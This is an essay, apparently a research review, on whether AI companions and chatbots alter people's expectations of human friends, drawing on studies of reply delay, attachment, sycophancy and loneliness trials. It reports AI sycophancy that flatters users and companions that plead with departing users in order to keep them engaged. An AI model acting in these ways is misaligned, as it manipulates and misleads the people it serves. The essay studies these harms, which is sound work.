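People are less tolerant of long waits in spoken conversation. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had people talk to nine virtual-reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened people's impressions, particularly beyond 4 seconds. Replies seemed quicker if the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", while a loading icon and sound made no significant difference. In another virtual-reality experiment, reported in *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), lifelike behaviour during the wait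 increased people's engagement and their sense of a relationship with the character.

People seem to accept a pause from a voice agent more readily when it resembles human hesitation. But even the fastest replies in the study by Maslych and colleagues took several times as long as the usual gap between human speakers, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a voice model that replies as quickly as a person or faster.

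*The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* compared replies from a companionship chatbot after about 3 seconds with replies after 10 to 60 seconds, using 160 adults in Taiwan. The effect of the delay differed between young and older users. Together with the results for novices and experienced users, this makes it unlikely that one delay would suit everyone.

### From fast machines to slower people

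All these experiments asked people about the partner who had replied quickly or slowly. They show that timing matters within a conversation, but they didn't measure how people later reacted to somebody else's timing. We therefore don't know from these results whether fast machines raise people's comparison level, the standard they bring from past relationships to new ones. Even if experienced users have learned to expect instant replies from chatbots, they may keep a separate standard for people, as most of the children who learned to say "bungo" seemed to do.

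A customer service field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found a different kind of carry-over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes the experiment, in which human agents used AI to help them answer customers. According to Chen and colleagues, customers who had just seen a chatbot fail to understand them took unusually fast replies from these agents as a sign that they were still talking to the bot. Their messages then became more negative.

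These customers had mistaken a person for a machine rather than become impatient with people. Fast replies help freelancers get hired, but here they counted against the agent. The same mistake could affect friendships if people begin to suspect that software writes their friends' texts. A prompt reply would then be weaker evidence to Maya that her friend cares, even if she was happy to wait for one.

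## How experience with a machine could change what people expect of each other

Although it favours AI companions, *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who get used to a machine's tireless empathy may think worse of the conditional, limited empathy they get from each other. In the long run, this could deepen the loneliness that such machines seem able to relieve.

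The worry rests on five premises:

1. People learn from past partners how much responsiveness to expect.
2. They carry what they learn from one partner over to others.
3. They also carry it over from machines to people.
4. Machines supply enough of their experience to make a difference.
5. The resulting change is harmful.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each were 70% likely and independent of the rest, the probability that all five are true would be about 17% (0.7⁵). The actual probability would be somewhat higher because the premises are not independent. For example, evidence that people carry expectations from one person to another also makes it more likely that they carry them over from machines.

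### Objections to the premises

The best evidence that people learn from past partners what to expect of others is Bigelow's finding that infants respond most to strangers who respond to them about as contingently as their mothers do. But adults' expectations can stay wrong despite decades of experience. *Undersociality*, by Epley, Kardas and colleagues, reviews research in which people underestimated how positively others would respond when they reached out. One proposed reason is that people judge their own approach by how competent it is, while the recipient judges it by its warmth.

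This shows that people do learn, but slowly or selectively. Someone who expects a cool response may not reach out, and so misses the experience that would correct that expectation. It also means that many people start with expectations that are too low. A machine that raised those expectations a little would make them more accurate.

People expect different things of different partners, so what they come to expect of one may not carry over to another. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe a survey in which Americans said that siblings should care for each other a great deal, with little keeping track of favors and little authority on either side. They expected less care between a boss and an employee, but more keeping track of favors and more authority. A woman whose sister always picks up the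 phone does not expect the same of her boss. Carry-over is therefore more likely within one kind of relationship, such as from one friend to another. Expectations could still carry over from machines to people, because many companion apps offer the roles of friend and romantic partner.

Adults know that a chatbot is a machine and that a friend who doesn't answer at three in the morning is asleep, but knowing the difference may not stop them from carrying expectations over from machines to people. Similarly, a man who has spent a week in a good hotel knows that his flat has no cleaner, but he may still mind his dirty bathroom more than he did before. Reinecke and colleagues propose studies of whether people will begin to expect humans to act more like AI, but they report no results.

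People can also notice how a machine differs from a person and prefer the person. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, one commenter feared that companion bots would keep users from making real friends "because the bot will always be superior". Another did not want a relationship that validated everything, and appreciated a husband who disagreed.

Whether people get enough experience with machines to change what they expect of each other depends on which kind of experience matters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which 72% had tried an AI companion but only 13% used one every day. Chatbots therefore probably account for a small share of most teenagers' conversation, but a third had chosen a companion over a person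 for a conversation about something important or serious. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other help with mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress.

Suppose Tom has 200 exchanges a week with people and 20 with a chatbot, so the chatbot accounts for 9% of his exchanges. If he confides in a friend once that week and in the chatbot four times, the chatbot accounts for 80% of his confiding. If people learn what to expect when they are upset separately from what to expect at other times, 80% is the relevant figure.

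The change may not be harmful, although harm is the easiest claim to take for granted. Higher standards may be justified in someone used to neglect. A woman whose parents ignored her and whose husband ignores her too may learn from a chatbot what it is like when somebody seems to listen. She may then, with good reason, become less satisfied with her marriage. The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* quotes a user who wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me".

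Whether a new standard is reasonable depends partly on whether people can meet it. Most people can listen and be kind, but hardly anyone can be available at every hour, so a user who came to expect that would be disappointed in nearly everybody. A user who came to expect constant approval would be even worse off, because she would resent her friends for being honest.

### Five mechanisms and what they predict

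Machines could also affect relationships without changing what anyone expects. Researchers and commentators have proposed several mechanisms, which predict different effects.

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced the comparison level in 1959. It is roughly an average of the outcomes a person has had or knows about, with more weight on the ones that come to mind easily. Satisfaction depends on how far a relationship exceeds or falls short of it:

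satisfaction = what the relationship gives − comparison level

Suppose Lena's past friendships average 6 out of 10 for responsiveness. Her friend Sam rates 7, so her satisfaction with him is 7 − 6 = +1. She then starts using a chatbot that rates 9. If the chatbot makes up 20% of the standard she judges Sam by, that standard (her comparison level) rises to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, and her satisfaction with Sam falls to +0.4, even though he is as responsive as before. If the chatbot's weight exceeds one third, she becomes dissatisfied with him.

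Lena may keep seeing Sam every week but enjoy it less if the chatbot can't replace what she does with him. Thibaut and Kelley thought that whether people stay in a relationship depends on a separate standard, the best they could get elsewhere. She may also feel lonelier. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Interaction Frequency with AI on College Students* uses a common definition of loneliness as distress at a gap between the connection a person wants and what they have. By that definition, a higher standard is enough to make someone lonely even if their social life stays the same.

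Displacement means that people spend less time with each other, though they may find each other just as satisfying as before. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, a preprint, argues that asking a person for empathy is often an imposition, and that people often respond with unwelcome advice. A chatbot is always available and gives sympathy without conditions. The preprint predicts that people will therefore stop seeking empathy from each other and stop giving it.

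*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) compares loneliness to hunger or pain, as a signal that prompts people to call an old friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline. If an AI companion soothes the feeling, they may never make the call. Relieving loneliness is usually counted as a benefit, but it could also displace human contact.

According to *Human 2.0?*, users of AI companions spend nearly four times as long with them as users of chatbots such as ChatGPT spend with theirs. Heavy use alone does not show that companions replace time with other people, because the hours could come out of television or sleep as well as time with friends.

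Loss of practice could weaken people's social skills. People learn by practice to wait for a reply, disagree without quarrelling and make up after an argument, and they seldom need to do any of these with a chatbot. The computer scientist Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people." If so, the effects should build up slowly and fall mainly on the young, since adults with decades of practice have less left to learn. Chatbots could also have the opposite effect, because 18% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey used AI companions to practise social interactions.

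If learning is partner-specific, people form separate expectations for chatbots and friends, as they already do for bosses and sisters, and nothing carries over from one to the other. This is hard to confirm, because a study too small or too short to detect carry-over would also find none.

Attachment theory suggests that a dependable machine companion might make its user more willing to approach people, if it served as a secure base the way a caregiver does for an infant. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. He considers the secure-base evidence the most tentative part of his case.

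| Mechanism | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison level | Lower satisfaction with people, without less time spent with them | Users judge a friend's slow or critical reply just as they did before |
| Displacement | Less time with people and fewer requests for their help | Chatbot use replaces only solitary activities |
| Loss of practice | Weaker skills at waiting, disagreeing and repairing | Long-term young users handle conflict as well as non-users |
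| Partner-specific learning | New expectations of machines, none of people | Expectations of people change after use of a machine |
| Secure base | More confidence with people | Users approach people less when the companion is available |

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once and cancel out in a general measure. If a companion gave Lena the confidence to see more people but made time with each of them a little less satisfying, her score on a loneliness questionnaire might not change. The effects should also reverse differently when someone gives up the chatbot. The person gets the time back immediately but may not spend it with friends. Their comparison level should gradually return to where it was as memories of the chatbot fade. Recovering lost skills would take practice.

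### Contrast effects

Experiments in which people judged their real partners after seeing unusually attractive strangers may seem to support the comparison-level account. In 1989 Douglas Kenrick, Sara Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg reported that men who had looked at nude photographs from Playboy were less attracted to their wives or girlfriends and less in love with them. Slate's *The replication crisis meets pornography* (2016) calls this a textbook finding. The women in the study showed no such effect.

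The finding matters here because nobody supposed the men could leave their wives for the models. *How attractive are your options* points out that an attractive person doesn't have to be a realistic alternative to affect how someone sees a partner. A chatbot could likewise raise what people expect of their friends without being able to replace them.

But the 1989 result has not held up well. According to IFLScience's *Perhaps porn doesn't make men fall out of love after all*, the study involved 63 men, and nobody published an attempt to repeat it for 27 years. If half the men saw each type of picture, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few photographs. A study that small can detect a modest effect only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is.

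In 2017, Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues published three attempts to replicate the effect, with a much larger total sample, and did not find it. Balzarini told PsyPost (2017) that the effect may be very small or may not exist. Kenrick had advised on the materials and procedure, so carelessness in copying the experiment is unlikely to explain the failure.

The question is still open for material stronger than photographs. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which men who watched a sexually explicit film rated their partners lower than men who watched something non-sexual. A film may have an effect that photographs lack, or this result may also fail to replicate.

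Even a reliable contrast effect would be only loosely relevant to AI companions. These experiments measured judgements made just after exposure, mostly of looks and affection, while the worry about companions is that months of use could change how people expect a friend to respond. Months of conversation might change a person's standards even if a few pictures do not. On the other hand, people can take into account why a friend responded as she did (she was at work, she was tired). The original study therefore provides only weak support for the comparison-level account, and the failed replications do little to undermine it.

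### Can a companion be an attachment figure?

De Freitas argues that people form true and unusually strong attachments to AI companions. He relies on four established markers: staying close to the attachment figure, feeling distress at separation, turning to it for comfort (a safe haven) and using it as a secure base.

As evidence of closeness, he cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships, so the strength of the bond may depend on how the product works and who chooses it. For separation, he cites Replika users who expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the study, but less than a pet. For comfort, he cites experiments in which talking with a companion temporarily relieved loneliness.

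De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other partners offer only in part. A celebrity doesn't reply, a pet doesn't discuss your day, and human partners do both but are not always available and sometimes judge. He sees constant availability as a strength and would keep it, along with validation and empathic replies, while removing abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises. Someone worried about comparison levels might want to restrict the features he would keep.

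The more original part of his account is about giving care. People want not only to seek protection but also to provide it when someone else seems distressed. A companion can trigger this desire to provide care by expressing needs of its own, for example by pleading with a user who tries to say goodbye. Leaving is then harder because the user gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs her. Photographs and search engines don't trigger the desire to provide care in this way.

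This is a different theory of displacement, in which users neglect friends because they give their care to the machine. De Freitas draws two predictions from it. The first is that the companion's displays of distress should be better at keeping users in the conversation when users are more attached to it, for instance because it has been personalized. The second is that guilt or a sense of responsibility towards the companion should help explain any withdrawal from people, even after researchers account for how much comfort it gives. Nobody has yet confirmed either prediction, but both are specific enough for a study to disprove.

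Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues were more sceptical about attachment in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers used the same four criteria as De Freitas. They distinguished attachment from companionship, the sense that someone is present, and the habit of seeing machines as humanlike, although researchers often treat all of these as the same thing.

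In one of the 12 studies, 90% of the surveyed students who used Replika felt moderate to high social support from it. Feeling supported may be part of having a safe haven, but it does not show that a student would grieve if the app closed, or that she explores more boldly because of it. De Freitas's own evidence has a related weakness, because he draws the markers from studies of different people. To show a full attachment, researchers would need to find all four markers in the same users.

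The review describes its set of studies as not exhaustive. The set was reconstructed after the records of the original search were lost. A narrative review can also show only that these studies did not establish attachment, not that attachment is absent.

Whether users are truly attached matters much more for some mechanisms than for others. If they are not, the secure-base prediction loses its theoretical support, because a secure base is by definition an attachment figure. The comparison-level account does not require attachment, because people can get used to a service such as next-day delivery without forming a bond with the person who provides it.

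### Does friction teach people anything?

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in Science by the social psychologist Anat Perry, gives the fullest defence of the friction that machines leave out. It accompanied *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found in experiments that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. Perry explained in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that we learn how to fit into the social world from other people's disapproval: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." In her view, a chatbot that sides with its user distorts this feedback, and the more distorted feedback people get, the less they know how to deal with one another.

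Perry's argument is about approval. It would not apply to a chatbot that told a user plainly that he owed his sister an apology, even if the answer came in half a second at four in the morning. The argument therefore supports limits on flattery, but not slower replies or restricted hours.

It also assumes that friction from people carries useful information. Some does, but a boy whose classmates mock his accent, or a patient whose exhausted doctor brushes her off, learns little from it. The case for empathic AI draws on such failures. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that people tire of empathizing, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things. They also cite evidence that people disclose more to a machine because they worry less about its judgement, and feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding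 in a person.

Inzlicht and colleagues were partly answering Perry, who argued in 2023 that empathy matters to people because it takes the giver some effort, whereas a machine's empathy takes none. Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, says that their paper was less a celebration of AI than a defence of it against critiques first made by Perry. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make that effort, but regard this as an open empirical question.

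Inzlicht and Paul Bloom, who wrote the paper with two others, have since put more weight on the risks. According to Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom wrote that year that AI companions could be better company than many real people. A few months later, he and Inzlicht joined Zohar in arguing that moderate friction helps people learn and find meaning, while too much overwhelms them and too little doesn't help. This pattern resembles the midrange hypothesis about infants, but the evidence for it in adults comes from effort on tasks. Zohar and colleagues extend it to friendship by analogy and don't measure how much friction a friendship needs.

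They do not want to take companions away from everyone. They write that denying one to an isolated 85-year-old widow would be cruel, and that the loss of corrective feedback matters less for her than for an adolescent still learning to make friends. This fits the loss-of-practice account, which predicts the most harm to people with the most left to learn. A 14-year-old with no friends is a harder case because he has the most to learn from other people's disagreement, but taking away his companion would not bring him into contact with those people.

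## Randomized experiments with chatbots

A survey that finds AI companion users lonelier than non-users can't show whether the loneliness or the use came first, because lonely people may be more likely to take up a companion. Random assignment solves this problem. Since 2024, several teams have randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, or to either a chatbot or another activity, for periods ranging from a few minutes to four weeks.

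Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, come closest to measuring what people expect of each other. They ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and registered their main analyses in advance. Participants discussed personal problems with chatbots that ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and style. The affirming chatbot agreed with and supported the user's views. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking a side.

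Making a neutral chatbot takes some effort. Cheng and colleagues found that when users ask for personal advice, AI models affirm what the users have done 49% more often than people do. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore had a model review each of the neutral chatbot's answers and remove any remaining validation. Two of the studies also included a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

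### After one conversation

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with the affirming or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

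| Kind of support | Importance: from people minus from AI | Received: affirming minus neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | −0.04 | 0.07 |

For information, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The affirming chatbot had its largest lead on understanding and recognition, two kinds of support that people wanted mainly from those close to them.

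The third study tested whether such a conversation affects how people think about the next one. Each of 592 people named the person they would normally go to with their problem, discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to have to work harder to be understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

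An effect of 0.18 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the affirming chatbot would expect more effort about 55% of the time.

The two results point to different mechanisms. Expecting more effort suggests a less favourable view of the confidant, which fits the comparison-level account. Having talked enough requires no change in that view and fits displacement. This second effect may not be specific to machines, since a long talk with a sister could also reduce someone's need to call a friend, but the study had no human listener for comparison. The researchers also did not check whether people later had the conversation or how hard it was.

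### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study ran for three weeks with 1,364 people, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to the affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They picked from 16 topics the researchers had built around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

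Users of the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03). Users of the affirming chatbot also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

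The two groups did not differ detectably in how understood they felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, or whether they thought themselves better than average. So the affirming chatbot's users saw their friends as often as the neutral chatbot's users did and felt as well understood by them, but were less satisfied. The comparison-level account predicts the same for Lena, who still sees Sam every week and finds him as responsive as ever, but enjoys their time together less.

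The satisfaction result calls for caution for two reasons. First, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had listed in advance but not as a main outcome. Second, the result compares only the two chatbot groups, because satisfaction was measured in surveys during the three weeks and the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 could therefore mean that the affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. The neutral one could plausibly have done some good if it calmly set out a friend's side of a quarrel.

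### Why were they less satisfied?

Ibrahim and colleagues think that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to matching people in how understood participants felt. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the affirming group, the difference was only 0.13 points.

The researchers tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. The narrower gap accounted for 0.079 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%, and the remaining difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for the difference on its own.

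The analysis has a weakness, because the gap is the difference between two ratings, one of people and one of the chatbot. The affirming chatbot narrowed the gap mainly by raising the rating of the chatbot. But satisfaction with social life is probably linked mostly to the rating of people, since someone who feels understood by her friends tends to enjoy seeing them. The analysis multiplies the chatbot's effect on the gap by the link between the gap and satisfaction, so it could produce a sizeable estimate even if feeling understood by a chatbot had no effect on anyone's friendships.

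Bad advice is another possible explanation. The affirming chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots did, and its users had stronger intentions to follow it. A man told he is right to refuse his brother a favour may then have an unpleasant week with his brother. His social life would have got worse without any change in the standard he judges it by.

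Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral chatbot did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This counts against the idea that affirmation simply turns people against their friends, but it doesn't cover what people did over three weeks. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic advice made people more convinced they were right. The choice of comparison chatbot may matter, since people might react more to criticism than to praise.

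### Which chatbot do people prefer?

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled chatbots, in random order, and then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

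Each of these conversations had only three turns, and people's first impressions of a warm chatbot may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to its internal activity as it wrote. Multiplying the vector by a larger number made the model joke more, profess more feeling and show more interest in the relationship, while a negative number made it cold and formal. Each participant got one of five multipliers from −1 to +1.

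In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. But attachment to the warm versions did not fade in the same way. Their users were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

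Most of these effects peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3 on the same scale. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, although people noticed the memory.

The trial found no sign that warmth made people's social lives worse. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, users of warm and cold versions differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This narrow interval leaves little room for harm. The warmer settings were also much more sycophantic in automated tests, so one might have expected some of the dissatisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. However, a person can have plenty of friends and not feel lonely but still enjoy those friends' company a little less than before,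 and this measure could miss that.

The two trials also differ on whether feeling understood by a chatbot grows with use. This feeling rose over three weeks with the affirming chatbot, but fell by 1.7 points a week in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and fell faster with the warmer versions. The trials used different models and questions, and half the people in the British trial were debating politics.

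### What about speed and availability?

Neither trial varied contingency. All three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots answered every message, so the sufficiency index was 1 in every group. The extra editing step may have made the neutral chatbot a little slower, but the researchers did not set out to study delay. Participants also followed the same schedule whichever chatbot they had. Something about what the chatbot said must therefore have lowered satisfaction in the affirming group. The result is evidence about affirmation and gives no reason to think that prompt replies or constant availability also lower satisfaction.

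No trial seems to have assigned people to companion chatbots that differed only in response time or availability, and then measured what the users expected of other people. Most experiments with chatbots that delayed their replies lasted a single session and measured what people thought of the chatbot. The closest experiment on availability removed access to AI altogether.

### Two weeks without AI

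For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

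The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |

Daily surveys showed the same increase in social contact, and the difference between the groups grew over the two weeks. Time spent working, mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

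When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 42% described little or no change and a similar share described an improvement. About 19% said they had sought more interaction, and 8% had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Others had more free time or fewer distractions. Asking a relative for a recipe is also a reason to call them, so chatbots may displace human contact even when nobody uses them as friends.

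The result is less secure than random assignment might suggest. Participants knew they had given up AI, and those who did so for two weeks may have felt they ought to report some benefit. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, so the 14-day group also had more money to spend on going out. Before the final survey, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, though a reanalysis that adjusted for this gap gave similar estimates. Because everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, the sample probably left out the people most attached to AI.

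People's loneliness fell by the same amount regardless of how much time they normally spent with AI. This weakens the case for displacement, since the heaviest users had the most time to regain and should have benefited most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking others for help. Self-reported minutes may also be too imprecise to show a pattern.

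Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Members of this group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference. The renewed contact with people may have lasted even after AI was available again. But only 442 of the original 625 participants answered this survey, and those for whom the experiment went well may have been more likely to respond.

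Giving up AI removes prompt replies, constant availability, approval and practical help all at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of availability. It also compares only constant access with no access, so it can't show whether a chatbot that shut down at midnight would leave its users with more friends than one that stayed on.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Experiments that start people on a chatbot have mostly found that loneliness eases temporarily or doesn't change, though one might expect it to increase if giving up AI makes people less lonely.

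*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness just before and just after people used an AI companion. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking with another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. People had underestimated how much the companion would help. Loneliness also fell during a week-long experiment.

To find out why talking to an empathic companion chatbot reduced loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's conversational skill did. In another experiment, they asked about loneliness only after the conversation and still found the benefit, so the earlier results did not depend on people trying to give a better answer the second time they were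 asked.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues looked for a more lasting change by randomly assigning 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after the chats.

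The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone can feel less alone for an hour after each conversation and still be no less lonely two weeks later.

Li's experiment is also evidence that more responsiveness is not always better. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and was always available, but the students benefited more from talking to another first-year student, who had a timetable and problems of their own. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did express more care towards each other than towards Sam.

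A fellow student can also introduce you to other people. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam. The comparison between Sam and a fellow student may not tell us much about an isolated widow, because most of the students were only mildly lonely at the start and had a campus full of potential friends.

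In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 155 people, however, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

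Replika users did differ from the word-game players on one measure, the desire for company, support or someone to talk to. Theirs was higher after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference was gone by the end of the third. This counts against the argument that companion chatbots soothe loneliness and so remove the urge to seek people out, at least in the short run. However, the questions did not specify a human being, so some users may have been thinking of Replika.

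Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, generally a positive one. But they did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike, and these people may have been inclined to rate everything about it more highly. Seeing Replika as more humanlike was not associated with higher scores on the separate measure of social health. Replika was also not especially hard to give up. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of Replika users had kept using it, while 62% of word-game players had kept playing.

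### Who do people turn to next?

If users gradually come to prefer a chatbot for personal matters, it could displace conversations with people without making anyone lonelier in the short run. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice.

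People rated the AI above the human listener mainly when they had chosen the AI. The AI's messages were equally empathic whether or not people had wanted to talk to it, so their prior preference affected how they experienced the same kind of support.

Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that one experience makes another of the same kind more likely.

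| Assigned partner | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Most of the difference came from the people who talked to a human. A five-minute conversation with an AI hardly changed the overall share who preferred AI, while one with a stranger led many people to switch their preference to humans. One reason may be that people expected strangers to be more judgemental than they turned out to be. After talking to a human, people rated human listeners one standard deviation less judgemental than before.

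This fits research by Epley and colleagues on people's tendency to underestimate how well others will respond. If that tendency is at work here, taking every problem to a chatbot could leave someone expecting too little of people. The usual worry about companion chatbots is that their users will expect too much.

In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, longer use shifted preferences towards AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial's main results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and Shi and colleagues analysed its data on preferences. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

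Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Open-ended | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Impersonal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

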